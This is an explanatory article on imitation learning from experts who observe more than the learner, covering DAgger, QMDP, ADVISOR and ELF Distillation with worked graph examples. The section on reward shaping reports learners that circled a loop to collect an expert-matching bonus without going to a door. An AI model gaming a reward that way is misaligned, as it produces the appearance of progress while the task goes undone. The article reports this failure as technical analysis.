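# Impossibly good experts: Sanjiban Choudhury and colleagues on imitating an expert who knows more than the learner

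## The problem: an expert who sees what the learner cannot

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to act by copying an expert, which may be a person, a planning program or another trained model. Most work assumes that the expert and the learner see the same things. When the expert sees more, the learner may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, and trying to copy it can make the learner perform much worse than it could have. In *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) named such experts "impossibly good" and asked what a learner can still learn from them. Sanjiban Choudhury, who works on robot learning at Cornell University, is a co-author.

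In their example, a robot has to fetch a phone from an apartment it has never entered. It has a camera but no information about where the phone is, so it must search room by room. Because the apartment exists only in simulation, its designers can write an expert that has the floor plan and the phone's location and computes the shortest path to the phone. They can run this expert in as many apartments as they like to collect perfect demonstrations. Every demonstration goes straight to the phone, so none shows what to do after entering a room without it, which will happen often at test time.

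It is unclear how often this problem arises in practice. In *SPOC*, Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained a robot to find objects by imitating only shortest paths in simulated houses, yet it still explored and backtracked in unfamiliar houses. One plausible reason is that a shortest path through a large house crosses several rooms that don't contain the target, so the demonstrations happen to show how to leave a room. The phone story describes one way imitation can go wrong, but saying when it does requires precise terms.

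### Policies, rewards and partial views

Such a task is usually described formally as a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the reward depends only on those and perhaps the new state. A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action. Its value is the average total reward it collects from a given point onward. Training tries to increase this value averaged over the possible starting states, which Walsman (2023) writes as $V^{\text{init}}_{\pi}$ for a policy $\pi$ in *Curating Visual Information in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the paper as a chapter.

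A robot with a camera gets only an observation, such as a picture of one side of a room, rather than the state itself, and quite different states can produce the same picture. This makes the process a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. The latest observation is no longer enough for a good decision, because whether to try the kitchen depends on whether the robot has already looked there. The policy must therefore use the history, which is everything the learner has observed and done so far in the episode.

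In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. This needs no expert, but in a task like the phone search the reward comes only at the end, and a robot that starts out moving at random may hardly ever reach it. Imitation learning instead gives the robot the expert's choice of action at every step. Walsman and colleagues say this approach often needs far less data and is easier to train, provided a powerful expert is available.

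### Two ways to copy an expert

Behaviour cloning is the simplest method. The expert performs the task many times, producing a fixed dataset of situations and the actions the expert took in them. The learner trains on this dataset to predict the action from the situation. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure used to train a program to label photographs.

A driving program's mistakes affect its later inputs, unlike those of a program that labels photographs. Bagnell's lecture slides, *Learning by Cheating*, give the example of a car learning when to change lanes. The recordings of human drivers include the distance to the exit, the traffic, any disabled vehicle on the shoulder, and the driver's own previous action. Drivers mostly do what they were doing an instant ago, so a classifier that repeats the previous action can score 99% on the recordings. On the road, the previous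 action is the car's own, so after one mistaken "yes" to changing lanes, the classifier keeps outputting "yes" and the car never aborts the manoeuvre.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put a number on the damage. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert visits, and the task lasts $T$ steps. If the learner stayed in those situations, it would make about $\epsilon T$ mistakes. But a first mistake can take it somewhere no demonstration covers, where it may go on making mistakes until the end. There are $T$ chances for that first slip, each with up to $T$ steps of consequences, which gives

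$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the total cost of a policy (each step costing between 0 and 1), $\hat{\pi}$ is the learner and $\pi^*$ the expert. At a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the optimistic count is one mistake and the bound allows a hundred. The bound is tight, in the sense that there are tasks where the extra cost really does grow with the square of $T$.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which moves the lessons to the places where the learner goes wrong:

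1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included, while the recorder stores the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action it would have taken there.
4. The new labels join all the earlier data, the learner trains again on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

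After enough rounds, one keeps the policy that does best on held-out trials. In an optional variant, the expert takes control part of the time in early rounds, so that a very poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations no later policy will encounter.

The guarantee becomes $J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. Ross and colleagues tested this in a kart-racing game with a human expert. A kart trained by behaviour cloning kept falling off the track however much data it got, because the recorded laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

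The other symbol, $\epsilon_N$, matters more here. It is the lowest imitation error that any policy available to the learner achieves on the situations visited in training. DAgger gets close to that error but can't get below it. If the expert's action depends on something the learner can't see, $\epsilon_N$ stays above zero. A robot facing four closed doors, with a phone behind one of them, will disagree with an expert that knows the phone's location three times out of four, however long it trains.

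### One state, two observations

Walsman and colleagues build this mismatch into the formal problem. The learner and the expert observe the same underlying state $s$ through different functions, so the learner sees $O_L(s)$ and the expert sees $O_E(s)$. The learning algorithm never gets $s$ itself. A single run through the apartment therefore yields two histories, $\tau_L$ for the learner and $\tau_E$ for the expert, with the same actions and rewards.

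During training, the algorithm receives the learner's and the expert's observations, the reward, and the expert's advice, which is an action drawn from the expert's policy $\pi_E(\tau_E)$. It does not receive the transition or reward functions, and it can only query the expert for actions, not inspect how the expert chooses them. At test time, the learner no longer has the expert's observations or advice and must choose actions from $\tau_L$ alone.

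Among all the policies the learner could adopt under that restriction, call the one with the highest starting value the agent-optimal policy, $\pi^*_L$. An expert is impossibly good if and only if

$$V^{\text{init}}_{\pi_E} > V^{\text{init}}_{\pi^*_L}.$$

Suppose the apartment has four rooms, the phone is equally likely to be in each, finding it adds 1 to the score, and entering a room subtracts 0.1. The expert enters one room and scores 0.9. The best a learner can do is try the rooms in turn, which takes two and a half entries on average and scores 0.75, so the expert is impossibly good. A learner that has cloned the expert picks a door at random and stops if the phone isn't there, because the expert never showed it what to do next. It finds the phone a quarter of the time and scores 0.15 on average.

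No training method can remove the gap between 0.9 and 0.75, which exists because the learner doesn't have the phone's location, but the gap between 0.75 and 0.15 comes from the training and can be closed. The paper therefore takes the agent-optimal policy as its target. Scoring a learner against the expert combines the two gaps, and training it to match the expert action by action may do nothing to close the second. *Racing the Clock* (2026), a paper on object search by robots, starts from the same observation, stating as a general rule that a high-performing expert need not give the best supervision to a student with partial information.

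The definition is narrower than "an expert that has more information". If the learner always discovers the missing fact before it has to act on it, at no extra cost, the two values are equal and the inequality fails. A well-informed but clumsy expert can fail it too. And since the comparison is an average over starting states, nothing stops a lucky learner from opening the right door first and matching the expert in that episode. (Strictly, the inequality could also hold because the learner's neural network is too small to represent a good policy. The paper is about missing information, which a bigger network does not supply.)

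### Why anyone uses such experts

Labour is part of the reason people don't simply hire experts with the same view as the learner. Bagnell notes that it can be hard to get people to do the task well, produce enough data, or say how good each alternative action would have been. He proposes using a computer as the teacher instead. One builds a simulator, gives a planner or a trained policy whatever hidden information makes the task easy, and has it correct a student that gets only the sensor readings the real world will provide. Such a program can label any situation at any hour, as DAgger requires, without tiring as a human would.

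Ross and colleagues already used such an expert when they introduced DAgger. In their second experiment, on the game Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planner with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner worked from features of the screen image. In *Learning by cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first trained a driving agent that received the true layout of the streets and the position of every other road user, then used it to teach a second agent that had only camera images. The second agent was the first to complete every task in the original version of CARLA, a standard driving simulator benchmark. *RAIL* (2026) still describes this two-stage training as a common strategy in robotics, but notes that it leaves an "irreducible imitation gap" whenever the teacher's decisions depend on information the student lacks.

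Human experts pose the same problem, because people usually perceive more than a robot's sensors do. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, give the example of a driver who understands the scene better than the car's perception system does. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes a cleaner test, in which a robot must use its nearer hand to pick up a block that starts outside its field of view. An operator standing in the room sees the block and reaches with the correct hand at once, so the recording shows the choice of hand but nothing that explains it. More recordings of this kind don't help, because they all lack the same information. For such tasks, the study recommends that operators work without a direct view of the scene and include looking around in the demonstration.

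### Choudhury's all-knowing planners

Choudhury had met this difficulty some years before the 2023 paper, when he worked on drones and helicopters that have to plan a route or map a structure in a world they have only partly seen. He is an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell, where he leads a group that builds household robots. He describes his subject as interactive agents that "self-align" through a few interactions with people and their surroundings.

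Choudhury, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2017, often cited as 2018), in *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning*, trained policies for these jobs by imitating what they called a clairvoyant oracle, a planner that has the complete map during training. Planning without the complete map takes far too much computation, because the planner would have to weigh every map that fits what the robot has seen. The oracle can use a textbook shortest-path algorithm instead, and the learner learns from it which parts of a search are worth pursuing. In a test on helicopter routes through canyons, the learned search examined 18 candidate points and took 100 milliseconds. A standard search, A*, examined 2,531 points in seven seconds, and a greedy search using the same distance estimate examined 142 in half a second.

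The paper also works out what the learner ends up imitating, since it can't be the oracle itself. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the reward the oracle expects after action $a$ in the true state $s$. A learner with history $h$ that trains on these values behaves, at best, like a "hallucinating oracle" that scores each action by

$$\tilde{Q}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(s \mid h)}\,[\,Q(s,a)\,],$$

the oracle's score averaged over all the states that fit the history, weighted by how likely each one is. Planning researchers know this rule as QMDP, and it often works very well. Its weakness is that every $Q$ inside the average comes from an oracle that already has the map. The rule in effect assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action, so an action gets no credit for what it would reveal.

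An oracle that already knows the map has no need to gather information. This hardly matters in route search, because every step that extends the search also uncovers some of the map. It matters a great deal in an example from Choudhury and colleagues, in which a robot has to escape from a dark room. The robot cannot see the door, but there is a light switch, so its best policy is to turn on the light and walk out. The oracle knows where the door is, so it heads there every time and never touches the switch. The learner therefore picks up a blind search pattern that takes a long time to find the way out. Choudhury and colleagues suggested rewarding the oracle for reducing uncertainty, but left this for future work because uncertainty over every possible map is itself hard to compute.

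## When the expert's advice is enough, and when it is not

Copying an all-knowing expert fails in the dark room, but it can work in other problems where the learner has something to find out. Walsman and colleagues use three small graphs, in which an agent walks from node to node, to work out where copying fails. At the start of each episode, a hidden bit $X$ becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it keeps that value until the end. Two of the nodes are exits. One gives a reward of 1 if $X=0$ and the other gives 1 if $X=1$, while the wrong exit ends the episode with no reward. Each step subtracts a small amount from the total reward. The expert knows $X$ from the beginning, but the learner discovers it only on reaching certain nodes.

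With a step cost of 0.01, the average returns are:

| Example | Expert | Agent-optimal policy | DAgger | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| II | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| III | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

In Example I, the starting node A leads only to B, where the learner sees $X$, and both exits lie just beyond B. The expert has to pass through B too, so its recordings contain everything the learner needs. The expert and the learner both take two steps and score 0.98, so this expert isn't impossibly good.

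In Example II the path forks at A. The exit for $X=0$ lies beyond B, the exit for $X=1$ lies beyond C, and the learner sees $X$ on reaching either B or C. Its best plan is to guess a branch and walk back if the guess was wrong. This takes two steps half the time and four steps otherwise, for an average return of 0.97. But the expert never enters the wrong branch, so a cloned learner that reaches B with $X=1$ has no example to follow. If it walks on, as the expert always did at B, it takes the wrong exit, and its average return falls to 0.48. With DAgger, the learner enters the wrong branch during training, the expert advises it to turn back, and it learns the full plan.

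Example III moves the information to a third node, D, which is a dead end off A. The learner should go to D, read $X$, return to A and take the correct branch, for a score of 0.96. The expert has no use for D. Even if the learner strays there during training and gets good advice about what to do next, the advice at A is always B or C. An imitator therefore guesses, and wins half the time. (If B and C also have paths back to A, DAgger does slightly worse, at 0.46. Half of the advice at B is then to turn back, and the learner can't tell when that applies, so it wastes steps.)

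Walsman and colleagues found much the same pattern in small grid mazes, where the colour of a ball shows which of two doors is correct and the learner sees only the nine tiles in front of it. Behaviour cloning scored above 0.5 only in the maze modelled on Example I. In the mazes modelled on Example II, DAgger often reached the correct door but did worse than methods that also used the reward, because the expert's advice is ambiguous until the learner sees the ball. The learner faces this ambiguity only once in the graph, at A, but can face it at every tile along the way in a maze.

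### Coverage and correctness

The examples point to two separate requirements, and Theorem 1 of the paper makes them exact for an idealised learner that works like a lookup table. For each history in its training data, this learner plays each action as often as the expert advised it there. Let $\pi_D$ be the policy that chose the actions while the data was being collected. In behaviour cloning that is the expert, and in DAgger it is mostly the learner. As the data grows without limit, the table becomes the agent-optimal policy $\pi^*_L$ if and only if two conditions hold at every history $\tau$ that $\pi^*_L$ can encounter:

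1. **Coverage:** $\rho_{\pi_D}(\tau) > 0$, meaning that data collection has some chance of reaching $\tau$.
2. **Correctness:** for every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}\big[\,\pi_E(a \mid \tau_E)\;\big|\;\tau_L=\tau\,\big] = \pi^*_L(a \mid \tau),$$

meaning that the expert's advice, averaged over everything the learner can't see, equals the agent-optimal policy. (The printed formula leaves out the division by the probability of $\tau$, without which the action probabilities would not add up to one.)

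The proof has two cases. If the data never contains $\tau$, the table has no entry for it and the learner's behaviour there is undefined, so coverage is necessary. If the data does contain $\tau$, the frequency of each piece of advice approaches the average on the left of the equation as the number of samples grows. The table then agrees with $\pi^*_L$ exactly when the two sides are equal.

Behaviour cloning fails in Example II because of poor coverage, which DAgger fixes by changing $\pi_D$. Theorem 2 states that for some tasks with impossibly good experts, correctness fails for every choice of $\pi_D$. Example III proves this. The agent-optimal policy at A goes to D with probability 1, but the expert advises D with probability 0 whatever the value of $X$, so any weighted average of the expert's advice also gives D probability 0.

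Both theorems are about recovering the agent-optimal policy exactly, and they don't show how much an imitator loses by missing it. Suppose that in Example II $X$ is 0 with probability 0.7. The best plan is always to try B first, which scores $0.7 \times 0.98 + 0.3 \times 0.96 = 0.974$. A learner that matches the frequencies of the expert's advice tries B first only 70% of the time, so its first guess is right with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, and it scores 0.9716. Correctness fails here, but the learner loses only 0.0024, compared with 0.48 in Example III. It can also easily avoid this loss by taking the most frequent advice instead of matching the frequencies. That rule doesn't help in Example III, because the expert never advises going to D.

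The lookup table is also a severe idealisation. A neural network generalises between similar histories, and with camera images it has to, since the same history hardly ever occurs twice. It may therefore behave sensibly on histories that the data never covered, so a real system probably doesn't need strict coverage. Generalising is much less likely to make up for a lack of correctness, because more training only fits the network more closely to the wrong labels.

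### Why the averaged expert doesn't look around

Correctness averages the expert's choices, while the clairvoyant-oracle work averaged the expert's scores for each action. *Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search* (2021) notes that averaging the scores gives the QMDP rule, also known as hindsight optimisation. The two averages can lead to different behaviour, as a standard puzzle shows.

A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the other door earns 100 points, opening the tiger's door earns nothing, and listening loses 1 point but reveals where the tiger is. Listening first therefore earns 99 points, while guessing earns 50 on average. An expert who knows where the tiger is never listens, so a learner that copies its choices has to guess. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, use this puzzle to argue that QMDP, and imitation learning built on it, will also guess.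 This is right for learners that copy choices, but QMDP itself would listen with these numbers. It assumes that the tiger's position will be known after the next action, whatever that action is, so it scores listening at 99 and each door at 50.

QMDP therefore chooses to listen only because listening delays the decision, and it would value a delay that revealed nothing just as highly. In Example III, this can trap the agent in a loop if B and C have paths back to A. At A, going to B scores 0.97 on average (0.98 if $X=0$, and 0.96 if $X=1$ and the agent has to walk back), while going to D scores 0.96. QMDP chooses B or C, which score the same. At B, walking on to the exit scores 0.49 and turning back scores 0.97, because an agent at A that knew $X$ would be sure of the reward. The agent therefore returns to A, having learned nothing about $X$, and repeats the trip forever. The survey *Online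 Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) points out that QMDP's estimate of a situation's value is always an upper bound on the true value. Here the estimate is 0.97, and the best any learner can do is 0.96.

Arora and colleagues had drones in mind. A drone searching for a car can climb for a coarse view of the whole area. But it earns its reward only by inspecting the car up close, so an expert that knows the car's position never climbs.

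### When the hidden fact comes out by itself

In many tasks the learner doesn't need a detour to find the missing information, because it picks it up as it acts. Swamy and colleagues asked whether a learner that remembers its whole history can then eventually match the expert. As in the graphs, each episode has a fixed context that the expert can see but the learner can't.

Their simplest case is a row of five slot-machine arms, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and pulls it, with occasional mistakes. The learner doesn't know, but after each pull it gets a signal, sometimes false, of whether that arm is correct. A few pulls should be enough to identify the correct arm. Yet under many settings the behaviour-cloned learner picked an arm at random and kept pulling it for 2,000 steps, ignoring signals that it was wrong, and so did no better than chance.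 This fault, called "latching", also keeps the cloned car from aborting its lane change.

The cause lies in how the learner revises its beliefs. Write $c$ for the correct arm, $a_i$ for the pulls so far and $o_i$ for the signals. With all arms equally likely at the start, the two methods lead to

$$p_{\text{clone}}(c \mid h) \propto \prod_i \pi_E(a_i \mid c)\,P(o_i \mid a_i, c), \qquad p_{\text{DAgger}}(c \mid h) \propto \prod_i P(o_i \mid a_i, c).$$

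The extra factor $\pi_E(a_i \mid c)$ is appropriate for the expert's recordings, where a pull is strong evidence about the correct arm because the expert knew which arm that was. At test time, the cloned learner still applies the factor to its own pulls, even though they are guesses and provide no evidence about the correct arm.

Suppose the expert makes a mistake 1% of the time and 5% of the signals are false. The learner tries an arm at random and gets the signal "wrong". The probability that this arm is correct should fall from 20% to about 1%. With the extra factor, it rises to 84%, and each further "wrong" signal for the same arm raises it again. In a run with these settings shown on Bagnell's slides, the cloned learner pulled one wrong arm 98 times out of 100, while DAgger pulled the correct arm 98 times out of 100.

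An expert who makes more mistakes can produce a better clone. If the expert errs 20% of the time, the same first failure lowers the cloned learner's confidence to 17%, which is just low enough to make it try something else. In Bagnell's run, it settled mostly on the correct arm. Swamy and colleagues found sharp boundaries like this one, where a slight change in either error rate took cloning from success to complete failure. DAgger-style learning matched the expert everywhere except where half the signals were false and so carried no information.

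Their general result concerns the average gap per step between expert and learner over an episode of $T$ steps. With $J$ now standing for total reward, the argument on Bagnell's slides gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\big(J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)\big) \;\le\; \frac{H}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_{\text{on}}(t),$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{on}}(t)$ is the learner's error at step $t$ on histories it produced itself, and $H$, like $u$ in DAgger's original guarantee, is the most that one wrong action can cost. To derive this, one charges each of the learner's choices with the reward it loses compared with the expert's choice at that moment, and then adds up the charges. If the learner gradually identifies the context, $\epsilon_{\text{on}}(t)$ shrinks towards zero, and so does its average over a long episode.

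Behaviour cloning measures the learner's errors on the expert's histories. Converting them into errors on the learner's own histories means multiplying by how much more likely the learner is than the expert to produce a given history. That ratio can become huge once the learner has done something the expert never would. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some tasks early mistakes permanently keep a cloned learner from performing as well as the expert, even if its measured error falls to zero.

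They then tested this on two simulated running robots that had to hold a target speed known only to the expert. The HalfCheetah got a signal showing whether it was above or below the target, and the Ant received the target itself after 200 steps. Giving the learner the last five steps of history made behaviour cloning worse on average. With DAgger, the same history caused no sharp decline, and late in the episode it made the learner's predictions of the expert's actions more accurate. With four runs per method on two tasks, the results support the theory but don't show how often latching occurs elsewhere. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) presents a more general framework, in which the hidden information can change during an episode and some influences are hidden from the expert too. It derives the results of Swamy and colleagues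 as a special case.

The guarantee averages early mistakes over a long episode, so they matter only when the episode is short. This is why DAgger stays at 0.97 in Example II, below the expert's 0.98. The guarantee also depends on the learner coming across the information while doing the kind of thing the expert does. Pulling any arm of a slot machine reveals something, but in Example III only D reveals anything, and an imitator would not go there even in a longer episode.

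### A clinic and its future calls

An all-knowing expert fails to teach other things besides exploration. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) trained a program to book patients into a simulated clinic with four doctors. About a hundred people call, one after another, and the program must assign each caller to a doctor or turn them away at once. Roughly a quarter of the calls are urgent, and these tend to come late. The penalty is 200 for refusing an urgent patient and 50 for refusing a routine one. Sending a patient to a doctor they didn't ask for carries a tenth of the penalty for refusing them. The program's decisions don't affect which calls come in, so it has nothing to explore.

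One of the experts knew every future call. Another sampled 30 possible futures and chose the action with the lowest average cost across them, on the assumption that the rest of the day would become known straight after the decision. That is the QMDP idea under another name (operations researchers call it two-stage stochastic planning), and it suits this task, where information is free. The average costs over 1,000 test days were:

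| Expert | Expert's own cost | Learner, one round of training | Learner, DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all future calls | 1299.2 | 2137.4 | 1957.0 |
| Plans for 30 sampled futures | 1647.2 | 1678.5 | 1674.2 |

Imitating either expert worked better than a simple greedy rule, which gives patients the doctor they prefer whenever possible and scored 3380.1 (lower is better). But the expert with the better score produced a much worse imitator. That expert turned away 1.2% of urgent patients, while its imitator turned away 15.0%, or 11.5% when trained with DAgger. The second expert's imitator turned away 6.0%. Even a planner that used a single estimate of the future produced a DAgger learner that scored 1943.3, slightly better than the one trained on the expert with perfect foresight.

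Suppose, for example, that a routine patient calls, and there is a 40% chance that an urgent patient will later need the slot. Accepting costs 80 on average and refusing costs 50, so the program should refuse. But the all-knowing expert accepts in the 60% of futures where no urgent patient needs the slot, so a learner that follows the majority of its advice accepts every time. The learner goes wrong because it copies only the expert's choices, which don't show how much was at stake in each future. Averaging the costs would take that into account.

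DAgger lowered costs by about 8% when the learner imitated the all-knowing expert, but changed them by less than 0.3% when it imitated the planner that sampled futures. That fits the two conditions of Theorem 1. Training on new situations improves coverage, but the all-knowing expert's advice in them still depends on calls that the learner can't foresee. The evidence comes from one task with synthetic patients, and Gawas and colleagues acknowledge that late urgent calls may favour an expert that plans for several futures. One round of training with such an expert took almost 24 hours with 30 sampled futures, compared with half an hour with the all-knowing expert.

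## Using reward to find where the expert can be followed

Unlike the expert's choices, the reward shows how much the learner can gain or lose. A learner trained on both could copy the expert where that works and use trial and error elsewhere. But it is hard to identify where copying works, and the simplest ways of combining imitation and reward include no step for doing so.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, illustrate the problem with a choice between $N$ doors. The first door has a combination lock whose code never changes, and opening it earns 1. The other doors have no lock. One of them, picked at random in each episode, earns 2, and each of the rest costs 2. A learner that doesn't know which door earns 2 should always enter the code and collect 1. The expert does know, so it goes straight to that door and never touches the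 lock. A learner that copies it opens one of the $N-1$ unlocked doors at random and earns, on average,

$$\frac{2-2(N-2)}{N-1} = -\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1},$$

which is about −1.56 for ten doors.

A common remedy is to imitate first and then switch to reinforcement learning. Here that is worse than never imitating, because the imitator has learned to avoid the locked door. Reinforcement learning must first undo that habit and then find the right code by chance, which almost never happens if the code is long.

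### Fixed mixtures

Walsman also describes three ways to combine reward and imitation. The simplest adds an imitation loss to the reward objective at every step. A variant, N-Distill+R, also rewards the learner for reaching situations where it will go on agreeing with the expert. The third has no imitation loss, but adds a fixed bonus to the reward when the learner's action matches the expert's and subtracts a fixed penalty when it doesn't. All three keep the balance between reward and imitation fixed across situations.

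Example III, where the learner must visit the dead end D to find out which exit pays, shows what a fixed balance can cost. Suppose the learner goes to D with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses, so that its average return is $0.48 + 0.48p$. The usual imitation loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action. At the starting node this is $\ln 2 - \ln(1-p)$, because the expert only ever advises B or C, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. If the loss has weight $\lambda$, the best compromise is

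$$p = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{0.48},$$

or zero if $\lambda$ is above 0.48. With $\lambda = 1$ the learner never goes to D. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it goes there 79% of the time and scores 0.86 instead of 0.96. A tiny weight would bring it closer to 0.96, but would also take away most of the expert's help everywhere else.

The simplest mixture may not converge. In *Distilling Policy Distillation*, Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) constructed a small task in which the learner's policy oscillates forever because the expert can distinguish two states that the learner cannot. The standard update makes the learner agree more with the expert in the situations it currently reaches, but doesn't account for the new policy reaching different ones. Rewarding future agreement, as N-Distill+R does, fixes the oscillation but doesn't remove the conflict between the two goals. *RAIL* reports poor results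 for COSIL, a method much like N-Distill+R, and attributes them to an imitation term that favours actions that are bad for a learner with a partial view.

### ADVISOR

Weihs and colleagues let the balance vary from one situation to the next. Their method, ADVISOR, trains an auxiliary policy that has the learner's observations and does nothing but imitate. Where this policy can predict the expert's action, the learner imitates too. Where it can't, the expert is probably using hidden information, and the learner trains on reward instead. The loss in situation $s$ is

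$$w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}}(s) + \big(1-w(s)\big)\,L_{\text{reward}}(s), \qquad w(s) = e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E(s),\,\pi_{\text{aux}}(s))}.$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the auxiliary policy's action probabilities are from the expert's, and is zero if they are identical. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the weight falls. If the expert's choice of action is never random, $w$ is the probability the auxiliary policy gives that action, raised to the power $\alpha$. With three unlocked doors to choose from, that probability is 1/3, so $\alpha = 4$ gives a weight of 1/81 and the learner trains almost entirely on reward.

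Weihs and colleagues tested this with four doors and a ten-digit code. Each digit has three possible values, so there are 59,049 possible codes. The best pure imitation method scored −0.59, and the best combination of imitation and reinforcement learning without ADVISOR's weighting scored −0.17. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, which an agent can get by choosing the locked door and entering a wrong code. ADVISOR scored 1. Presumably the expert supplies the code once the learner chooses the locked door, and this advice is easy to copy because the code never changes.

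ADVISOR also did well in some standard navigation tests. Simulated robots that had to reach a given point in a building succeeded 88.2% of the time with ADVISOR, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning alone and 78.2% for a fixed mixture. When the robots had to find an object instead, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better, with a success rate of 31.6% to ADVISOR's 29.9%, although ADVISOR's rate had been twice as high as reinforcement learning's after a tenth of the training.

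But advice can be easy to copy and still be wrong for the learner. Walsman's dissertation shows this with a fourth graph, Example IV. From the starting node A, the agent can go to B or C. Both exits lie just beyond B, while at C the learner sees $X$, the hidden bit that decides which exit gives the reward. The expert goes from A to B whatever $X$ is, so the auxiliary policy predicts this move perfectly. The weight on imitation at A is therefore 1, the reward has no influence, and the learner goes to B. At B the expert's advice does depend on $X$, so ADVISOR puts more weight on reward, but by then the learner has already chosen B over C. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, ADVISOR scores 0.48 on average, while a learner that visits C first scores 0.96.

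### ELF Distillation

The remedy that Walsman and colleagues propose is ELF Distillation, short for Explorer Learning from Follower. Where ADVISOR measures how well the learner can copy the expert's next action, ELF estimates how much reward the learner would collect if it copied the expert from now on. It trains two policies, both with only the learner's observations. The follower imitates the expert, and the explorer looks for reward. Training repeats these steps:

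1. The explorer starts an episode and acts for a random number of steps, after which the follower takes over until the end.
2. The expert labels the situations in the episode with its own actions, and the follower trains to copy them without regard to reward.
3. A value estimate, $v_F$, trains on the rewards that came after the switch. It predicts how much the follower will collect from a given history onward.
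4. The explorer performs new episodes alone. Each reward $r_t$ becomes $\hat{r}_t = r_t + v_F(\tau_{t+1}) - v_F(\tau_t)$, so the explorer earns extra when it reaches a situation from which the follower would do better.
5. The explorer trains on these rewards by reinforcement learning. In situations where $v_F$ is above a chosen threshold, it learns by imitation, which is faster.

After training, only the explorer is used. Step 1 includes the random switch because the follower alone would rarely leave the expert's path. Starting the follower from places that only the explorer reaches lets it practice there and provides data to train $v_F$.

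In Example IV, suppose the follower has already learned all it can. At A, without knowing $X$, it goes to B and guesses, so $v_F$ is 0.48. At C it knows $X$, and it can copy the expert's advice exactly: go back to A, on to B, and through the correct exit. That takes three steps, so $v_F$ is 0.97. At B, without $X$, it is one step from a guess, so $v_F$ is 0.49. The explorer's two options at A therefore earn

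$$\text{A to C: } -0.01 + 0.97 - 0.48 = 0.48, \qquad \text{A to B: } -0.01 + 0.49 - 0.48 = 0.$$

The learner is rewarded for the detour immediately, although the task's own reward is still three steps away. This works because $v_F$ is the value of a policy that has the learner's view. The expert would score 0.98 from A and 0.97 from C, so shaping with the expert's own value would discourage the detour by giving it a reward of −0.02.

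The explorer still has to reach C by accident before $v_F$ can reflect what happens there. Walsman points out that early errors in $v_F$ can also persist. If the estimate for a situation is too low, the explorer goes there less often, so the follower gets less practice there and the estimate stays low. Giving the follower a larger share of the training at the start might help, but it often wouldn't help to train the follower completely and then freeze it, because the explorer's episodes determine which situations the follower needs to learn about.

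### What the shaping guarantees

Adding to the reward is risky because a learner may collect the addition without doing the task. This happened with the fixed bonus for matching the expert. In one maze, learners found a loop where they agreed with the expert on most steps, and they circled it collecting bonuses instead of going to a door.

ELF's shaped reward is safe from this, because the added terms cancel over an episode:

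$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[r_t + v_F(\tau_{t+1}) - v_F(\tau_t)\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + v_F(\tau_{T+1}) - v_F(\tau_1).$$

The value after the end of an episode is zero, and the value at the start doesn't depend on what the policy does next. Shaping therefore changes every policy's average total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In Example IV, shaping subtracts 0.48 from both the informed route and the guess, leaving 0.48 and 0. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved more generally that adding the change in any function of the state to the reward doesn't alter which policy is best, and that no other change, apart from rescaling the reward, is safe in every task.

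The guarantee holds even if $v_F$ is badly wrong, but a bad estimate slows learning. Czarnecki and colleagues tested good and bad experts in a corridor with a reward at one end and a penalty at the other. When the expert always walked to the penalty, every method that copied its actions failed. A learner whose rewards were shaped by that expert's value still found the reward. When the expert walked to the reward, shaping helped, but copying was much faster.

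ELF uses a threshold because of that difference in speed, but the threshold has no such guarantee. In Example IV, a threshold of 0.4 is below the follower's value of 0.48 at A, so the explorer would copy the move to B, just as it does under ADVISOR. A threshold of 0.9 does no harm, because the explorer then copies only after it has seen $X$. A higher threshold is safer, but the explorer gets less help from imitation.

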